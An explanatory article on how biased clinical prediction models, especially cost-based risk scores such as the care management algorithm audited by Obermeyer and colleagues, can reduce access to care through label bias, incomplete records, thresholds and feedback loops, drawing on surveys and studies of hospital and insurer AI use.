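# How biased clinical AI can lead to unequal access to healthcare: the evidence and the mechanisms

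## How a clinical prediction comes to decide who gets care

Clinical AI loosely means computer programs that estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of a hospital stay next year, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, or how urgent a referral is. Many of these estimates only inform a doctor, but others help decide who gets a nurse, a scan, a transplant or a paid carer. Bias in those estimates affects access to care, meaning whether a patient is offered or receives a service. The quality of the service and the patient's later health are separate questions. If a program tends to rate members of a particular group as less ill than they are, it shuts out people who are just as sick as those who get in, whereas errors that are equally common for everybody waste places.

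A hypothetical health system has 20,000 adult patients and 300 places in a programme for people with serious long-term illness. A nurse phones each person in the programme every week, sorts out their medicines and books their appointments. Nobody has time to read 20,000 records, so software gives every patient a risk score, a number that predicts need, illness or some future event. An administrator then offers places to the patients with the highest scores first. Two of the patients, Adams and Brown, have equally bad heart failure. Adams sees a cardiologist four times a year. Brown works shifts, lives two bus rides from the clinic, and sees a doctor only when he can no longer breathe lying down.

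### From the record to the service

The problem can start years before anyone runs the program, with the care each man received. A medical record is mostly a log of contacts with doctors. Adams's record holds blood tests, heart scans and several coded diagnoses, while Brown's holds two emergency visits. Any group that gets less care, whether because of distance, cost, language or how doctors treat its members, tends to have thinner records for the same illness.

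Developers then train the program on the records of past patients, fitting it to predict what happened to them. They would like to predict need, but the records don't measure it directly, so they pick a recorded quantity to stand in for it, such as cost, a hospital admission or a diagnosis code. This stand-in is the proxy label. The program has label bias if the proxy misstates need by different amounts in different groups. An error of about the same size for everyone does little to favour one group over another. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) mentions the best-known case, a care management algorithm that took patients' use of health care as a sign of how ill they were and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. A group's share of the training data matters as well, since a program trained on few patients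 like Brown has little data on which to base a prediction for another.

Many current programs first convert the record into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, called a learned representation, and compute the score from that list. During training the program adjusts how it makes these lists until they are useful for predicting the label, and nobody chooses what each number stands for. A learned representation can therefore carry information that no one entered on purpose, such as a patient's race or how easily they can get to a clinic, because other entries in the record reveal it. It can also lose information. If the training records of people like Brown had too little detail to distinguish the very ill from the mildly ill, both kinds of patient end up with nearly the same list.

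The program produces a score, such as a 20% chance of hospital admission within the year. The score is well calibrated if about 20 of every 100 patients given that score are admitted. For access, it matters whether this holds within each group. Suppose that, among patients given a 20% score, 20 of every 100 in one group are admitted and 30 of every 100 in another. The score then understates the second group's risk, and if that group is small, a check on all patients together will hardly show the error. Calibration is also measured only against the label, the outcome the program is trained to predict, so a program can predict cost perfectly in every group and still be wrong about illness.

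A score affects a patient's care only when it is compared with a threshold, the score above which a patient gets a service or is flagged for attention. If the nurse programme has 300 places, the threshold is the score of the 300th patient on the list. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024), a review of seven disputed algorithms, separates scarce services like this from decisions such as lung cancer screening, where the number of places isn't fixed and the sensible threshold is the level of risk at which the expected benefit of a scan equals its costs. In screening, a patient whose score is wrongly below the threshold misses a scan. In the nurse programme, the same error also gives the patient's place to someone else. How close a patient is to the threshold can matter more than the size of the error. Scoring the 299th patient two points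 too low may lose him his place, but the same error would change nothing for a patient at the very top of the list.

A nurse or administrator then usually reviews the list, removing some names and adding others. This can correct the program's errors, but it can also add to them, because doctors ask for exceptions for patients they know, and the patients they know best are those who visit often. Finally, the offer has to reach the patient, and a man who has just come off a night shift may miss a phone call at eleven in the morning. If Brown misses out on the care, his record will still contain little information, and developers may train the next version of the program on it.

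He will probably never find out, either. An insurer that refuses to pay for an operation normally has to tell the patient, who can appeal, but nobody tells the patient who comes 301st on a list. Jain and her co-authors, at a US government health research agency, analysed 42 responses to a public call for information about race and algorithms. The respondents, mostly professional bodies, technology organisations and academic groups, thought that bias could enter at every stage of building and using an algorithm, whether or not race was an input, and that patients were largely unaware of it. One researcher had interviewed women about a calculator used in their care, and most of them learned only at the interview that it took their race into account. The responses are opinions from people who chose to reply, so they don't show how common bias is, but they are consistent with the chain described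 above, where the fault can lie in more than one place.

### Counting the people a model misses

The most direct measure of lost access is the false negative rate, the share of people with a condition or need whom the model fails to flag. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 patients sick enough for the programme, and the model flags 80 in group A and 60 in group B. The false negative rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so a sick patient in group B is twice as likely to go without the programme.

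A gap like this can appear even when every score is right, so it does not by itself show that the model is biased. Suppose a programme screens people whose predicted cancer risk is at least 2%, and every prediction matches the person's true risk. In group A, 1,000 people have a 5% risk and another 1,000 have a 1% risk. We would expect 50 cancers above the threshold and 10 below it, so the programme would miss 10 of 60, or 17%. In group B, 200 people have a 5% risk and 1,800 have a 1% risk. We would expect 10 cancers above the threshold and 18 below it, so the programme would miss 18 of 28, or 64%. The miss rates differ only because half of group A has the higher risk, compared with a tenth of group B.

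Coots and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They applied an established lung cancer risk model to people in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study of scans for heavy smokers, and set the screening threshold at the recommended 2% risk. Among people who had lung cancer, the false negative rate was 44% for Hispanic people, 28% for Asian people, 13% for White people and 10% for Black people. Bringing every group's rate to about 15% would require thresholds of 1.1% for Hispanic people, 1.3% for Asian people, 2.1% for White people and 2.3% for Black people. Some low-risk Hispanic and Asian people would then get scans expected to do them more harm than good, for instance through needless biopsies, and some Black people who would be expected to benefit from a scan would no longer get one. Coots and colleagues conclude that equalising error rates can hurt members of every group.

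That argument seems right, but it depends on the risk estimates being accurate within each group. If the model understated the risk of Hispanic smokers, part of the 44% would come from that error, and a lower threshold for them would partly correct it. An evaluation therefore needs both the false negative rate, which is the share of sick people who go without care, and calibration within each group. Checking calibration against a label there is reason to trust helps show whether the score is at fault.

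### Formulas, risk models, image models and language models

The evidence on bias comes from four kinds of tool, and the steps from prediction to care differ among them. A hand-written formula, such as the equation for kidney function, has a few inputs and fixed weights that anyone can read. Jain and colleagues describe that equation's adjustment for race, which implied that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people and could keep Black patients from getting a transplant. The formula has no learned representation, and the race adjustment is visible in it. A trained risk model, like the one in the nurse programme, gets its weights from the records of past patients, so a bad label or a thin record can bias its predictions without anyone having written the bias down.

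Image models predict from a scan or photograph, so the quality of a patient's written record matters less when they are used. The labels used to train them, however, often come from doctors' earlier readings. In its yearly survey of hospital technology, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks about software that flags bleeds on head scans and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Such a flag can move a patient up the queue.

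Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often give a sentence advising a referral or a wait, with no score or threshold, and a clinician may or may not follow that advice. Calibration is hard to measure without a score, but the false negative rate can still be measured by counting how often the model advises against a referral among patients who needed one.

### How widely hospitals and insurers use predictions

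Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) give the latest national figures for US hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 round of the same survey. They found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. Predictive AI, which covers both trained models and older statistical scores, was used by 69%. Generative AI, which produces new text and includes language models, was used by 77%, more than double the share a year before.

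Several of the uses bear directly on access. About 70% of hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of patients on the wards, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up (the use closest to the nurse programme), 55% to help read medical images and 41% to recommend treatments. These figures are slightly imprecise. The 70% for ward patients is higher than the 69% for predictive AI as a whole, which is possible only because the two figures come from separate questions. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records and 68% had models from another outside developer. These models may have been trained on data from patients quite unlike the hospital's own.

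Insurers use predictions at least as widely. Sixteen US states surveyed 93 health insurers in late 2024 and early 2025 through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84% of the insurers used AI. Among those selling individual plans, 71% were using or exploring it for utilisation management, the review of whether care is necessary, and 61% for disease management programmes. For prior authorisation, where a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treating, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve requests and 12% to deny them.

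The 12% is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that only approves requests can still ration care. The requests it does not approve have to wait for a person, so if it approves one group's requests less readily, that group waits longer. On the other hand, "using or exploring" includes companies that have built nothing yet. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner on the same survey, ranks prior authorisation last of ten areas for models in production, at 29%. The survey covered individual, employer and student plans, but not Medicare or Medicaid, the big public programmes.

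Doctors have also adopted AI on their own initiative. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used it at work, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. By November, many physicians in a newer survey were using AI to make clinical decisions, according to Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026).

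### How many check for bias

Many hospitals use predictive models that they have not checked for accuracy or bias. Paige Nong and colleagues studied 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and only 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of the study. The university's School of Public Health adds that the study points to a growing divide between well-funded hospitals and poorer ones.

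The share has risen since. In 2024, 53% of US hospitals with predictive models checked them for bias, according to Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They counted a hospital as checking for bias if it had evaluated most or all of its models on its own patients' data. Among hospitals using machine learning, the share rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* by Richwine and colleagues, which gives no figure for 2025.

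Even these numbers probably overstate how well hospitals check for bias, because hospitals reported them themselves and "evaluated for bias" can mean very little. The American Hospital Association's 2026 form gives the example of "false positive parity" across patients of different races or conditions, which means that the model wrongly flags healthy people equally often in each group. If groups A and B each also include 900 patients who do not need the programme, a model that flags 90 of them in each group passes that check. It still misses 20 of the 100 sick patients in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that it had evaluated the model for bias without ever counting the sick patients the model missed.

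Humphreys reports that 63 insurers tested their models' outcomes for bias and 21 did not, while 59 tested the data that went into the models and 25 did not. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law, which may have made the answers franker. Testing for racial bias requires knowing patients' race, and some insurers have to guess it. The method they cited most often infers race from a person's first name, surname and address, and one company mentioned using speech technology. Wrong guesses put patients in the wrong group, and enough of them can make a real gap between groups look smaller than it is.

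## Why a model trained on past care can misjudge need

Label bias occurs when a proxy for patients' need, such as next year's spending, differs on average between groups of patients whose true need is the same. A model trained to predict the proxy learns that difference, and the more accurately it predicts the proxy, the more closely it reproduces the difference.

### Accurate about spending and wrong about need

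Suppose each unit of need leads to 1,000 dollars of spending in group A and 800 dollars in group B, whose members live further from a clinic. A model predicts everyone's spending exactly, and a care programme admits every patient with predicted spending of at least 4,000 dollars. Patients in group A qualify at need 4, but those in group B don't qualify until need 5. If each group has 100 patients at need 4 and 100 at need 5 or above, the programme admits all 200 from group A and only 100 from group B. If patients at need 4 or above count as sick enough for the programme, the false negative rate is zero in group A and 50% in group B.

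A calibration check against spending would not reveal this, since patients predicted to cost 4,000 dollars do cost that much in both groups. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), an initial evaluation based on costs suggested that the care management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs was well calibrated across racial groups. Moving the cut-off doesn't help either, because at any single cut-off people in group B must be 25% sicker than people in group A to get in. At 3,200 dollars, for example, group B gets in at need 4 and group A at need 3.2.

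All of the unfairness comes from one group spending 1,000 dollars per unit of need while the other spends 800. If both spent 800, the list would be in the right order and the hospital would only have to lower its cut-off.

England's health service divides money among areas using formulas based on how much care people use. NHS England's *Note on CCG allocations 2019/20-2023/24* (2019) acknowledges that this may not capture unmet need, and it adds an adjustment for deaths before age 75, which are recorded whether or not the person ever saw a doctor. The note also reports higher need scores for some coastal areas and areas with older populations, possibly because of better diagnosis, treatment and recording of dementia. This suggests that an area's need score can rise because doctors there got better at finding and recording an illness.

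A model can also mispredict the proxy itself for one group, which is a different fault from label bias. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019) gives the example of a formula for paying insurers that predicts $8,000 in spending for people with mental illness or addiction when they actually cost $10,000. A developer can find and correct that error from the spending data alone. Correcting it does not remove label bias, because if these patients get too little care now, $10,000 is also too low a measure of their need.

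### When an extra feature makes the prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse under label bias. Developers often include all the information they have because they assume that a useful feature will improve the prediction and a useless one will do no harm.

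Their main example is about arrests and crime, but it also applies to Adams and Brown, the two heart patients from the nurse programme. Suppose this time that each man has four diagnoses on record, and that Adams lives next to the clinic. A patient who sees a doctor every few months is more likely to have his illnesses diagnosed, so Brown is probably the sicker man. Adams will probably still cost more next year, because he will keep going to his appointments. If the developers add distance from the clinic as a feature, the model will predict spending better but put the two men in the wrong order of need.

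To state this exactly, let X be the features already in the model and Z the extra one. The simple prediction S is the average Y′ among patients with the same X. The complex prediction C is the average Y′ among patients with the same X and the same Z. The theorem, slightly rearranged, is:

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(C | X)] − 2 E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

Here E is an average over all patients, Var(C | X) measures how widely the complex predictions spread among patients with the same X, and Cov(C, Y | X) measures how much those predictions rise and fall with true need. The left side is the extra squared error from adding Z, so a positive value means that Z made the predictions less accurate.

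Expanding the squares gives a Y² term on both sides, which cancels. This leaves the difference between the averages of C² and S², minus twice the difference between the averages of CY and SY. Among patients with the same X, S is the average of C, so the first difference is the variance of C around S and can't be negative. The second difference is the covariance. Adding a feature therefore never makes the predictions less spread out, but it reduces their average squared error against true need only if the covariance is more than half the variance.

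Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half live near the clinic and half live far away. Measured on the same scale, the near patients have a need of 4 and next year's recorded care of 5, while the far patients have a need of 5 and recorded care of 4. The simple model predicts 4.5 for everyone, so its average squared error on need is 0.25. The complex model predicts 5 for the near patients and 4 for the far patients, which matches recorded care exactly but gives an average squared error on need of 1. The formula gives the same increase, since the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, making the extra error 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

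A corollary applies to a single feature that changes the prediction by a fixed amount per unit. The model predicts true need better without that feature if, among patients with the same X, the feature's correlations with the proxy and with true need have opposite signs, or if it is uncorrelated with need. In the spending example, if the model had an exact measure of need but nothing that revealed a patient's group, and the groups were equal in size, it would predict 900 dollars per unit of need for everybody. Those predictions would be wrong about spending in both groups, but they would rank every patient correctly by need.

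The argument doesn't apply when the error in the proxy is random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that if Y′ equals Y plus noise unrelated to any of the features, more information generally helps. The best prediction of Y′ is then the best prediction of Y plus a constant, which doesn't change any patient's place on the list. This holds even if the noise is very large, but not if it is lower on average for patients whom the features identify, such as those who live far from a clinic. It is hard to believe that spending data meets this condition.

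The theorem has other limits. It treats the predictions as exact averages, as if the developers had unlimited data. It also concerns squared error, while a programme with 300 places selects patients by rank, and a model with a larger squared error can rank patients better. If the near patients in the example had need 4.7 and the far patients 4.3, adding distance would still raise the squared error, from 0.04 to 0.09, but it would put the patients in the right order. Applying the corollary also requires knowing how the feature relates to true need, which usually nobody has measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem with 25,918 felony arrests and had to simulate who really reoffended. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions under some assumptions about crime and worsened them under others.

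For health care, the researchers had a better measure of actual need, which was whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. They used data released after the original audit of the care management algorithm to train two models to predict future medical costs. The simple model used 128 predictors describing current health. The complex model used the same 128 plus 22 more covering past spending, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the simple model would enrol more of the high-need patients and more Black patients.

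This is good evidence that the effect can occur outside a made-up example, but it comes from a single synthetic dataset, which imitates the original to protect patients' privacy. The simple model also dropped 22 predictors together, so we can't tell from the comparison whether past spending or the demographic details caused the problem. Finally, a chronic disease counts only if someone has diagnosed it, so the measure used as ground truth may also have some label bias.

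### Thin records

Diagnoses are a more natural proxy for illness than spending, but they also depend on contact with doctors. *Bias in medical AI* notes that poorer patients get fewer diagnostic tests for certain diseases and are more likely to use several institutions, whose record systems may not match. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* adds that gaps in records also arise when doctors apply guidelines developed on one group to others. A gap can deprive the model of information it could have used to predict an illness, and if the missing entry is the diagnosis itself, a sick person counts as healthy in the training data.

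*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared survey answers with medical records for 134,513 participants in All of Us, a large US research programme. For 29 of 37 conditions, an illness the patient reported was more likely to be missing from the record if the patient had delayed care or struggled to pay for it. Records seem to miss many illnesses in both groups, and the differences were mostly modest. Records lacked 47% of reported cases of high blood pressure among people with poor access to care and 41% among the rest. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

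The researchers then trained a model to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It missed 43% of new cases among people who had delayed care, 42% among people who had trouble paying for care, and 34% among people with neither problem. When the researchers added illnesses that patients had reported themselves, the share of cases missed among people who had trouble paying fell to 31%, which suggests that incomplete records caused much of the gap.

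The result is less reliable than it looks. Only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, or about 310, developed diabetes, so each group's rate is probably based on not much more than a hundred cases. With so few cases, a gap of eight or nine points could be due to chance, and the paper's error margins of less than one point either way seem too narrow. The study also relied on recorded diabetes, so it counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as not having it.

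Measuring how much disease goes undiagnosed requires a test that everyone took. UK Biobank, a British research cohort, drew blood from all its participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used data from 186,449 of them. Of the people whose blood results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no sign of the condition in their records. The share was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results.

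For diabetes, only non-white participants were worse off under the model trained on diagnoses. When the programme could test a tenth of the people without a diagnosis, that model found 32% of the non-white participants with diabetes-range blood sugar, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. White participants did equally well under both. To achieve this improvement, however, the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetes range. Part of the difference may also come from the test, since the blood marker can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

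Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Doctors recognised it more often in deprived and non-white participants, by 11 and 14 percentage points over five years, and the severity of the anaemia didn't explain the difference. Disadvantaged patients therefore don't always have less complete records, and the direction of the difference has to be checked for each disease. Jeong and colleagues found that checking against later diagnoses can mislead. Among their main anaemia models, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who had anaemia at the time.

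*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines when unequal testing leads to an unequal model. Many developers label untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with the same symptoms, and 30 in each group are ill. Doctors test 90 people in group A and 50 in group B, without knowing who is ill, and find about 27 and 15 cases. If the model's inputs reveal a patient's group, a model trained on these labels estimates the risk as 27% in group A and 15% in group B, when the true risk is 30% in both. If the inputs don't reveal the group, the model estimates 21% for everyone, which understates the risk equally for both groups.

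Unequal testing did little harm in the simulations when doctors undertested the group at lower risk. The models' AUC, the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, differed between the groups by at most 0.01. Few of the sick patients were in the low-risk group, so mislabelling them changed little. The gap grew when doctors undertested the high-risk group. It also grew when the signs of disease differed between groups and doctors chose whom to test using signs that suited only one group. Heart attacks are a plausible real example, since women's symptoms can differ from men's.

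These results assume perfectly accurate tests and features that capture every direct cause of the disease, which no hospital has. Chang and colleagues also found that, in real admissions to a Boston hospital, Black patients were less likely than White patients to be tested for seven of nine common tests. This establishes unequal testing, but establishing undertesting would require knowing that the two groups were equally likely to be ill.

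### When a model's choices become training data

The bias described so far comes from care that patients received before the model existed, but once a hospital uses the model, its scores also shape the records on which developers may train the next version. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) described the same loop in policing, where officers find crime in the neighbourhoods they are sent to, and that crime enters the data used to decide where they patrol next. If the system counts only discovered crime, a small initial difference between two areas can lead it to send all patrols to one of them.

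Whether a care programme behaves like this depends on how the care changes the proxy. In the spending example, a group A patient at need 4 costs 4,000 dollars and gets a place, while a group B patient at the same need costs 3,200 dollars and does not. If the nurse's calls lead to extra appointments that add 500 dollars to the first patient's bill, the gap between these two equally sick patients grows from 800 dollars to 1,300 in next year's data. If the calls instead prevent a hospital stay and save 1,000 dollars, the first patient costs 3,000 dollars, less than the second, and a model trained on the new data will rank the second patient higher. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this second kind of loop self-negating. It corrects the unfairness only by taking the place from a patient the programme was helping.

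The loop is most dangerous when doctors withhold treatment from people with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for terminal cancer. A hospital that wants to treat fewer patients gives the therapy only to those a model expects to live longest, who are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would have gained most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model appears at least as accurate as before. A group that received poor care in the past could lose treatment in the same way, because an accurate model would predict worse outcomes for its members.

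The proof behind this example covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, the result reverses when high-risk patients get a beneficial treatment, such as a preventive drug. The treatment prevents some of the predicted heart attacks, so the model looks less accurate afterwards, which is a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed any outcomes. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one.

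Retraining can make such errors grow. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients. Whenever their model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death before retraining, as if doctors had trusted the prediction and switched to comfort care. The share of survivors who were wrongly predicted to die started at 20% and kept rising with each update, while the AUC, a common measure of overall performance, hardly changed. This share rose more slowly when the simulated doctors were sceptical of the predictions, and when the researchers retrained on all past data instead of only the latest batch.

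The simulation made the severe assumption that every trusted mistake causes a death, and it did not compare patient groups. It can explain how an error grows, but a gap between groups will widen only if the early errors also fall more heavily on one of them. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how that might happen. If doctors expect a disease mainly in one group, they diagnose it more often there, and the resulting statistics appear to confirm the expectation. Overall accuracy may improve while this happens. In an experiment with image classifiers, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that a bias towards one label grew over 90 rounds of retraining while average accuracy rose. The bias grew faster when the model had labelled more of its own training data.

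The evidence that such a loop could happen in health care is much stronger than the evidence that one has. The medical results above come from proofs and simulations, and *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) said that nobody had yet observed a loop in health care. A real one would be hard to detect because ordinary records don't show what would have happened to a patient without the model. Developers could break the loop by recording which patients a score had affected and accounting for this when they train the next version. They would also have to keep track of other models. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* points out that a model that prevents sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also prevents some of the deaths that follow it, which changes the data for any later model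 that predicts death.

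## Studies of scoring systems used to allocate care

Researchers can rarely see how a commercial risk score works, because the companies that sell these scores keep the details private. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited the care management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the label its developers had chosen, and the patients' later medical records, so they could measure the bias and trace its cause.

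The paper did not name the product. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The industry estimated that hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind, not just this one, to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How the algorithm chose patients

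The programme, much like the nurse programme that Adams and Brown were competing for, gave patients with complex illnesses more attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The developers had deliberately left race out.

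The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

The researchers studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All of them had insurance, mostly commercial.

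On average, the Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses and the White patients had 1.2. The Black patients made more emergency visits per year (0.35 versus 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 versus 4.9). Brown and Adams differ in the same way.

### Sicker at the same score

To check the scores, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the algorithm's predictions covered. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore generally had to be sicker than White patients to get onto the automatic list.

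To avoid relying on diagnoses alone, the researchers also compared blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated from earlier studies that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

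Part of the HbA1c gap may come from the test itself, as in the UK Biobank study. But that can't explain the gap in blood pressure, and five separate measures would be unlikely to all differ in the same direction if the scores were fair.

### Swapping patients across the threshold

The researchers then simulated who would have been on the list if the threshold had meant the same level of illness for both groups. They compared the number of chronic conditions in a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it. If the White patient had fewer, the two swapped places. The simulation repeated this with more pairs until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy in both groups.

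At the 97th percentile, this would have raised the share of Black people on the automatic list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% is best read as a measure of how far the algorithm's list was from one based on perfect knowledge of illness. It is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which no algorithm could know in advance. The figure also concerns the automatic list, and many people on that list never joined the programme.

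### Accurate about costs

A check of the scores against spending would have found almost nothing wrong, because Black patients went on to cost only slightly more than White patients with the same score. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

The label bias arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

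The data don't show why the spending differed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients, even when insured, have trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work. They also point to distrust and discrimination, citing a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

Spending had practical advantages as a label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, had judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The Society, eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined the magazine's requests to comment on the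 audit.

### Three labels compared

In the next experiment, the researchers changed only the label. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year.

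The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The middle columns give the share of all patients' costs or conditions that this 3% accounted for.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Share of the 3% who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

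Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, and the group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. This would matter if the programme aimed to cut total spending, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on services such as primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are therefore closer to what the programme can change, and the group's share of these hardly differs between the two models, at 18.7% with the total-cost label and 18.2% with the chronic-condition label.

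The 26.7% figure is also a more realistic estimate of what a new label could achieve than the 46.5% figure, because it came from a model that had to predict illness from the previous year's claims.

### What the doctors changed

Most patients on the automatic list cannot have joined, because the list covered 3% of the sample and enrolments made up only 1.3%, counting each patient once per year. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, which gave them a chance to correct the algorithm.

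They corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients the new model predicted to be sickest at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

These enrolment figures are the audit's closest measure of real access to care. They don't isolate the doctors' judgement, since enrolment also depended on which practice patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a doctor's review will fix a biased list. A doctor who sees one patient's file at a time can't easily notice that the scores are too low for a whole group.

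### The manufacturer's replication

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

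The replication answers the most obvious objection to the audit, that one hospital might be unusual. The 84% improvement should be interpreted more cautiously. It was measured using chronic conditions, and the new label was partly built from patients' health, so a large improvement on that measure is less surprising. The figure also comes from stored data, as nobody had yet used the new scores to enrol patients.

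The 17.7%, the 46.5% and the enrolment figures all come from one hospital whose patients were all insured, so they don't cover people without insurance. The researchers also didn't follow the patients who missed out to see whether they became more ill. The approach assumes that the sickest patients gain the most from a nurse's help. That is plausible, but some patients with five serious illnesses may be too ill for better-organised appointments to help them much.

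### Care management and readmission scores since 2019

In the 2019 paper, the researchers said they were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast interview from the health policy organisation KFF about how far the industry had come since the audit. In its summary, KFF emphasises that the context around the data determines whether AI is useful and fair.

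Other scores can favour different groups. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested three common ways of predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals can use such predictions to decide who gets extra help after discharge. The study covered 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. In both states, the false negative rate was higher for White and higher-income patients.

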